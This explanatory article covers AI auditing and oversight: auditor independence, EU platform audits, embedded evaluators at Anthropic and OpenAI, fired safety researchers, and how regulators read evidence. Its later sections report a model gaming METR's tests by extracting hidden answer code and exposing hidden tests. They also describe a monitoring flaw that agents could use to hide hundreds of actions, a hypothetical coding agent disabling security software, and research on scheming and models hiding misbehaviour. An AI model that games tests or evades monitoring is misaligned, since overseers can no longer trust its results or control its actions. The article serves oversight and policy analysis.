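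Auditors of AI depend on developers for access as well as money. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, CalMatters reports. Paying auditors from a central fund would remove the worry about fees, but an auditor would still have reason to stay on good terms with a developer that could deny it access next time. Assigned auditors therefore also need a legal right of access.

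### What platform audits in the EU have shown

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers the closest experience with audits of large technology companies. Very large online platforms and search engines must have an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. They choose the auditor, but under tighter rules than in Illinois:

- The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
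- It can't have audited the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements, and the platform has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform sends the report to the authorities and publishes it within three months of receiving it, removing confidential parts if necessary.

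Most platforms hired large accounting firms for the first audits and published the reports in late 2024. Several contained negative conclusions about particular duties. Paying the auditor doesn't guarantee a clean report, and companies can tolerate some criticism. But nobody has repeated a random sample of these audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so there is no good estimate of how much the auditors missed.

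Some duties are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform has a complaints form. But the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, such as harm to teenagers' mental health, and there is no agreed test of whether a platform has done enough. The detailed EU rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to judge their own compliance. If an auditor adopts those benchmarks, the auditor may only be checking whether the platform met its own targets. Illinois's audits of developers' own frameworks carry the same risk.

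Yearly audits are also slow. A fault on a large platform in September 2023 might not have appeared in a public audit report until about 14 months later. The European Commission opened its case against X before the first audits were finished, so it relied on other evidence. AI models change even faster than platforms. DeepSeek has released a new version about every two months, and at that pace a yearly audit could describe several versions that nobody still uses.

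### The case for a private market

A private market can supply experts whom governments struggle to hire. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for experts in fields from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health, in guidelines that Jefferson Public Radio describes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Private firms can put such a team together for one audit, pay market salaries and then offer the same team to the next developer. A public body would have to employ all these people or recruit them again for each audit.

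Private auditors can also start quickly. A developer that wants a check before an update can sign a contract within a week, whereas a public body might need months to choose a firm. The developer, rather than the taxpayer, pays for the audit. Auditors who compete for work may invent better tests, which matters in a field with few settled methods.

An audit that a developer wants can go deeper than one required by law. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues conclude that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. Assessors can then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Staff may also tell an auditor they trust about a problem that no document records, but they may be more guarded with a stranger sent by the state.

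Defenders of private auditing can add that an auditor's reputation is its main asset, since nobody will pay for the opinion of a firm that missed a disaster. But reputation hasn't always been enough. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The rating agencies were well known, yet sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

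Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. She asked what they avoid saying as a result. Such omissions would be hard for outsiders to detect, because an auditor can leave out a question without writing anything false.

### The case for public assignment

When a public body assigns auditors, a developer can no longer reward a friendly auditor with more work or drop a critical one. The public body can also compare developers by sending the same auditor, with the same tests, to several of them. The Gujarat results come from a different industry, but they support public assignment more directly than any evidence supports a purely private market.

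The problems with letting officials choose the auditor are mostly practical. They may pick one who knows little about the model in question, or favour firms with political connections. A lottery among licensed firms would prevent favouritism but make a poor match more likely. A developer could also fairly object to sharing its most valuable secrets with a firm whose security it has had no chance to check.

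Assigning auditors instead of letting developers hire them may matter most where the developer has the strongest reason to want a particular answer. A hired auditor is probably good enough for a routine check of whether the company published its framework on time, because anyone can see if the answer is wrong. The case for an assigned auditor is much stronger for determining how many serious incidents the company's monitoring missed.

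### Mixed designs

Governments don't have to choose between a free market and a civil-service audit team. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Combined with the licences that California's experts recommend, it could work like this, with invented figures:

1. Five developers pay an average of $4 million a year into a fund, in proportion to their revenue.
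2. A public agency licenses eight auditing firms and publishes the tests they must carry out.
3. The agency draws a firm for each developer, leaving out any with recent ties to it. The developer can object on grounds of conflict or security but has no veto.
4. The fund pays each firm a fixed $3 million, or $15 million in all.
5. The remaining $5 million pays other licensed firms to repeat a random part of each audit.
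6. A firm whose results repeatedly fail the re-check, with no good explanation, loses its licence.

This arrangement keeps the expertise in private firms and the cost off the public budget. It would work badly if only two or three firms qualified. A fixed fee also gives a firm reason to do as little work as the agency will accept, which the re-checks are partly meant to counter.

A lighter version would let the developer choose the auditor but have the regulator repeat a random sample of the auditor's work. This would need fewer licensed firms, and a state could introduce it sooner. Another version would let the developer choose an auditor for a single term of, say, four years, but not dismiss it for unwelcome findings or renew its term. The auditor would then have less to gain from pleasing the developer, at least until it started seeking work from other developers.

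More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers, as a further safeguard, to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff and full control over what they write. An auditor is less likely to leave out a problem if another group may find and publish it. The drawback is that more people would have access to sensitive systems.

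Illinois already has part of what a pooled fund would need. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, each large developer pays its share of the state's costs of administering the Act. Legislators could extend that fee to cover audits and let the agency appoint the auditors.

The EU charges very large platforms a similar fee to fund the Commission's supervision, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide yearly net income. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had calculated it. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees, because the Commission should have set the method in a different kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. A legislature that wants developers to fund their own auditors would do well to write the formula into the law.

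## What do evaluators placed inside the companies add?

Ordinary outside testers usually see only a finished or nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, can also study how the company trained the model, how its staff use it, what its monitoring software recorded and what worries its employees. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access. OpenAI's first contracts give outsiders much more access than they usually had, but less than its chief executive promised.

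### What an insider can see

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from outside. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without guardrails, and read the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about the results.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, assessed the same model and reported in July that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of "catastrophic scheming" than in the models it used for comparison. A model is scheming if it appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Tests like these show how a model behaves, but they can't establish whether its training rewarded deception. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that signs of scheming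 can increase during training and then disappear. An evaluator who can examine versions saved during training has a better chance of noticing them.

Outsiders find it even harder to judge how a company uses its own models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks examining the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. It described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

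METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

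Working on the premises can also be safer for the developer. The two researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. A remote tester with the same access would need login details that thieves could steal.

Having evaluators in place before an incident can save time afterwards. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then extended this to six. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators who already had a contract and knew the systems could have started sooner, though they would still have needed enough people to read the records.

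### From the September pledges to the November contracts

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks in the company's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Amodei argued that such evaluators were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic. He promised evaluators "employee-like access".

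Two more detailed proposals appeared within ten days. On 18 September, researchers and evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Three days later, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published Charnock and colleagues' paper, which recommends terms for embedding evaluators.

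On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding" (CNBC, 2026). The accord encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could do that by hiring an auditor for a short review, without giving anyone an employee's access.

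Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic said Faculty would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. It was also talking to METR and other nonprofit evaluators about pilots that they would fund themselves.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

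| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope |
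| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

The four jobs differ in how independent they are. METR can set its own priorities within its one training run. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This work may make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent opinion.

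### How the Apollo agreement works

Apollo will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training didn't encourage models to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests don't provoke them to do so.
- They haven't tried to do so when OpenAI's staff used them.
- If a model planned such behaviour, its reasoning would give it away.

For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and records of behaviour that its monitoring software flagged. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

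Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't yet approved.

Apollo can publish a claim from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that her team ignored a warning about a model for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn about the warning.

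OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a check like this. The engineer might be wrong or might have heard the story second-hand, and readers could mistake her remark for the company's own account. But a rule that let OpenAI add a correction or a dissenting statement would address those problems without letting the company decide whether the remark appears.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and whether misbehaviour would be detectable. In each, Apollo will explain its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

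The table compares these terms with Amodei's pledge, which Altman said OpenAI would match, and with the two proposals from September.

| | Amodei's pledge | Evaluator Forum letter | Charnock and colleagues (GovAI) | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems and records** | Broadly what internal risk-assessment staff can use | What senior staff doing similar work can use, except sensitive data belonging to customers and others | What staff doing similar work can use; any refusal needs a specific reason | Agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI may withhold information on listed grounds |
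| **Length** | Ongoing | No set length | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Four months |
| **Employees** | Similar access to staff as internal risk teams have | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Interviews, meetings and relevant internal messages | Staff OpenAI approves; their statements need confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| **Redactions** | For security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity or others' confidential information; not because a finding is unfavourable | Within a time limit, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | A narrow right to remove sensitive information; evaluators say whether it affects their conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence; not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
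| **Publication** | Evaluators report publicly | Findings, evidence, methods and terms of access | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |

OpenAI's terms and Amodei's pledge treat redactions similarly, and both let a company remove commercially sensitive material. They differ most on length and access to employees.

### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

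Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but other critics have made similar complaints about access.

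Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Transluce's work planned for 2027 would come closest, since it would cover how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors will get some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. The company consulted the assessors when it drew up the rules. It has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, because an evaluator might later work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could be required to wait before joining a competitor, as some US bank examiners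 must before joining a bank they have examined.

OpenAI could add that its employees don't see everything either. Companies commonly restrict staff to the systems they need, and Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits for evaluators. This is a good argument against letting Apollo read every file in the company, but a weaker one for letting OpenAI choose whom Apollo may talk to, since a safety researcher at OpenAI could presumably ask a colleague a question without first involving management.

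The November terms therefore don't amount to "employee-like access" in the ordinary sense, but they are still an advance on testing a finished model through an API. Mowshowitz, despite his criticisms, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, and the pilots could be a reasonable start if it later offers longer stays and freer contact with staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention the pledge.

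### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay directly for Accenture's work as an evaluator. The Evaluator Forum's letter says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Charnock and colleagues recommend the same. The partnership appears to conflict with this.

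The evidence from Gujarat suggests that letting the company under review pay its evaluator is already a serious problem. A wider partnership could make it worse, because Accenture might lose more than an evaluation contract if a harsh report damaged the relationship. A separate team at Faculty could reduce that pressure if its managers' pay and promotion didn't depend on the partnership, but the team would still belong to a company that profits from Anthropic's success.

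Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It decided to pay Accenture itself in the meantime because of the "importance and urgency of this work". Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put $1 billion or more into AI safety over the next five years.

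Few independent evaluators could do the work on a large scale. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Accenture can assign more people and may know more about how large organisations run their controls, so it could help find faults even if the public has reason to discount its reassurances.

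The planned nonprofit pilots would make the arrangement more credible, particularly if a nonprofit examined some of the same safeguards as Faculty. The Forum's letter calls for several evaluators and encourages them to explain where they disagree. Anthropic could also publish its contract with Accenture so that outsiders can see who can end it and on what grounds.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

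In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

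Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three fired researchers said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

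OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said it had also found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

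Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and Korbak says he received no written reasons. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the case concerned confidential information that the researchers had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That account fits both the researchers' claim that contact with outsiders played a part and OpenAI's claim that they broke its rules.

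The dismissals could weaken embedded evaluation even if OpenAI had good reason for them. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure what is safe to tell an evaluator. Balesni said some former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

A list of approved employees could help, because those on it would know they may speak. But someone with a complaint about a manager may not be on the list and could be reluctant to approach Apollo if Apollo must then involve OpenAI. The Forum's letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, and Charnock and colleagues want whistleblower protection for them. The employees who speak to evaluators need similar protection. OpenAI could also publish clear rules on what staff may share and let an independent body hear disputes before OpenAI dismisses someone for breaking those rules.

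### When no authority receives the findings

Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluation with inspection in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and US slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. These inspectors work for public authorities. Apollo and METR can gather similar evidence, but they can't order a developer to stop using a model.

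The summer pilot at OpenAI produced a 61-page report for the company. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it and bar them from disclosing the removal. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A regulator with the full report could have asked for proof and sent someone back to check.

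Without a regulator, pressure to act has to come from inside the company or from the public. METR's public report on its earlier pilot at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for cases where the company declines to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend putting a named senior employee in charge of the response and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to let evaluators communicate promptly and directly with company boards. A board can overrule managers, but it also has to consider the cost of delaying a profitable model.

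Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to eventually take particularly serious concerns to a government body when the company's own procedures fail. They leave this out of their minimum recommendations because it may be difficult to arrange while participation is voluntary. A developer that expected findings to reach a regulator might admit fewer evaluators or show them less.

Voluntary participation also puts companies that admit evaluators at a disadvantage, because they risk embarrassment and lawsuits that other companies avoid by refusing. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage. It would also stop a developer from ending the arrangement after a critical report or insisting on an "exit clause" that lets it block publication.

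Some authorities can already obtain the findings indirectly. The AI Office could probably request an evaluator's report from a developer if it needed the report to judge compliance with the AI Act. Courts can also order disclosure, as a US federal court did when it made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. But these methods only work if an official knows that a useful report exists, and a court case may come long after the danger.

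In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would create a more formal system. CNBC reports that under the bill, the government would license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI supports that part of the bill. Licensing would give the government some control over who carries out the tests, but Congress would still need to decide which authority receives the results and whether that authority can restrict a model.

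## Who decides what the evidence means?

Two people can accept the same accurate figures about a model and still disagree about whether it has become more dangerous. The developer, the regulator or a body of outside experts could make that judgment. Each choice requires different staff and tends to go wrong in a different way.

### Fewer flags, same misuse

Suppose users have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 1,000 of these are serious misuse, such as planning a cyberattack. The developer's filter flags suspicious conversations for staff to review. It catches 80% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. The next month, users behave exactly as before, but the developer has switched to a filter that flags only clearer cases. It catches 50% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.01% of the other conversations.

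| | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse caught | 800 | 500 |
| Misuse missed | 200 | 500 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | About 100,000 | About 10,000 |
| Total flags | About 100,800 | About 10,500 |
| Share of flags that are real misuse | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The number of flags falls by 90%, although misuse hasn't changed. If the developer announced the fall, many readers would conclude that the chatbot had become safer. If a critic cited the 100,800 flags from the month before, readers might think misuse was 100 times as common as it was, even though both reports would be accurate.

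The stricter filter might still be the better choice. It keeps about 90,000 innocent conversations out of review, and reviewers find one real case in every 21 flags instead of one in every 126. But it misses 300 more cases of misuse. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those users were trying to do, which the counts don't record.

A regulator should receive an estimate of the misuse itself, with the figures behind it:

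*estimated misuse = confirmed cases ÷ share of misuse that the filter catches*

This gives 1,000 cases for both the original filter (800 ÷ 0.8) and the stricter one (500 ÷ 0.5).

The developer can estimate the number of confirmed cases by reading a random sample of flags. A sample of 5,000 from the original filter would contain about 40 real ones. The share of misuse that the filter catches is harder to measure, because nobody sees the cases it misses. If the developer wrongly assumed that the stricter filter still caught 80% of misuse, it would estimate 625 cases and report that misuse had fallen by more than a third. Running both filters on the same conversations for a few weeks would expose the mistake, since the original filter would keep finding cases that the stricter one missed.

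The developer should explain the figures first, because its staff know when and why they changed the filter. But to check the explanation, or have someone else check it, the regulator needs the total number of conversations, the sample results, the evidence for the catch rate and the date of every change to the filter.

### METR's three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

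METR had to decide how to count the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each method has some merit. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, so it seems natural to score the attempt as a failure. But finding the hidden code also takes skill, and the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the doubtful attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, even though it seems like the neutral choice. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

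The choice also changes GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both. METR's tests are also weak in this range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

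METR called none of the three estimates robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models. A regulator that received only the standard figure of 11.3 hours wouldn't know how little METR relied on it.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model cheated, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported related incidents. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to hide it. As with the chatbot's flags, a falling count could mean less misbehaviour or that the developer sees less of it. METR adds that an ordinary test before release can't distinguish between the two, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

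METR says OpenAI's review of METR's post didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Three ways to divide the judgement

| Who interprets the evidence | What the regulator does | Expertise the regulator needs | Typical failure |
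|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Reviews the developer's reasoning | Enough to find a weak assumption in a specialist's argument | The developer builds its argument on a convenient assumption, and nobody tests it |
| The regulator | Analyses test results and records itself | Staff who could work on a developer's own safety team, including statisticians and security specialists | Too few staff fall behind, or concentrate on cases in the news |
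| An expert body | Asks for advice and decides whether to act | Enough to ask the right questions and understand the answers | The experts lack time or information, or the regulator ignores them |

### The developer argues and the regulator reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It is more specific than the safety frameworks developers already publish.

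Take the coding agent that sometimes turns off security software. Its developer might argue as follows:

1. The agent tries to turn off the software about 600 times in 4 million sessions a week.
2. A separate monitoring program blocks 95% of these attempts, which leaves 30.
3. Staff find and repair the remaining 30 within an hour, before anyone is likely to exploit them.

A regulator can review this argument without repeating all the developer's work. It can look for the step that matters most and ask for the evidence behind it. If the monitor blocks only 80% of attempts rather than the claimed 95%, 120 remain, and the staff may be unable to repair them in time. The regulator might therefore ask whether the developer measured the 95% on real customers' sessions or on easier tests.

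A simpler kind of safety case argues that a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question. METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research is an argument of this kind. Such arguments are harder to make when a model's measured ability depends so heavily on how testers count cheating.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offer a reason to let developers make the first case for what the evidence means. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so they want regulators and outside parties to oversee the companies closely, and they want governments to build expertise urgently.

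Outside groups with no legal role already review some of these arguments. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists reviews of companies' own risk assessments, including Anthropic's assessment of risks from automated research and development.

Safety cases have a long history in British industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and they can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but the official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that it missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, so they treated the work largely as paperwork.

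### The test of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make many of the necessary safety judgements on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that made these judgements, while the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

During the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA handed back to Boeing's unit most of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. By late 2016 the unit was responsible for 79 of the 91 plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

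The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

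Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, so that it could also work at low speeds. The inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

An international review by aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA. A US House committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had made wrong assumptions and withheld crucial information, and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the ten-second simulator test, although some employees acting for the agency knew of it.

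Another official review was more favorable to the system. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported that delegation was an effective part of certification and should continue.

The FAA's own staff also misjudged the danger. In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and the second crash followed three months later. Taking the judgement away from Boeing would not have been enough unless the FAA had also acted on alarming evidence.

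**What Congress changed.** In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but restricted it:

- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and they can contact the agency directly.
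- Managers who interfere with those employees' work can face fines.

An expert panel that Congress created under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, and that the changes had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against the employees.

The FAA's record also includes successes. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval system for AI, counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. The count leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines. Even so, the system works well for most aircraft, which shows that company employees can make many routine judgements reliably.

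AI regulators would have less to draw on than the FAA, which has decades of accident investigations and detailed technical standards. Developers also change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft. A regulator that relies on safety cases should therefore require a new one after any important change. It should also ask for the results that count against the developer's conclusion. For the coding agent, the developer would have to report the tests in which the monitor did worst along with its average of 95%.

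### The regulator reads the evidence itself

A regulator that analyses the evidence itself can choose its own assumptions and compare one developer with another. Officials could recalculate the chatbot's misuse assuming a lower catch rate, or apply the same method to five rival chatbots. But the regulator then needs people with much the same skills as a developer's safety staff.

In the EU, this work would fall to the AI Office's small safety team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people just before the office gained its powers in August. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, reports 37 officials in the responsible unit, A3.

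The job will probably require more than 150 people, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. It reports that recruitment is slow, largely because the EU's fixed pay scales can't match AI industry salaries.

Unit A3 also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, tportal reports, and the head of the AI Office ran it in the meantime. In January the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. He can rely on specialists, and knowing how the Commission works is useful in enforcement, but his lack of AI safety experience makes the quality of the unit's other three dozen staff more important.

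The United States has a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to the government's lack of technical expertise and regulatory capacity. They worry that rules covering too many models would distract officials from the most serious risks.

Raw evidence can quickly overwhelm a small team. If an official spent one minute on each of the 100,800 flags that the original filter raised for one chatbot in a single month, the work would take 42 weeks of 40 hours. In practice, the regulator would have to read samples and concentrate on a few questions.

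News coverage may determine which questions the Commission asks. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission mustn't put all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, because headlines shouldn't steer supervision. Those priorities were natural after the summer's break-ins, but harms that develop more slowly, such as a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users, might go unexamined.

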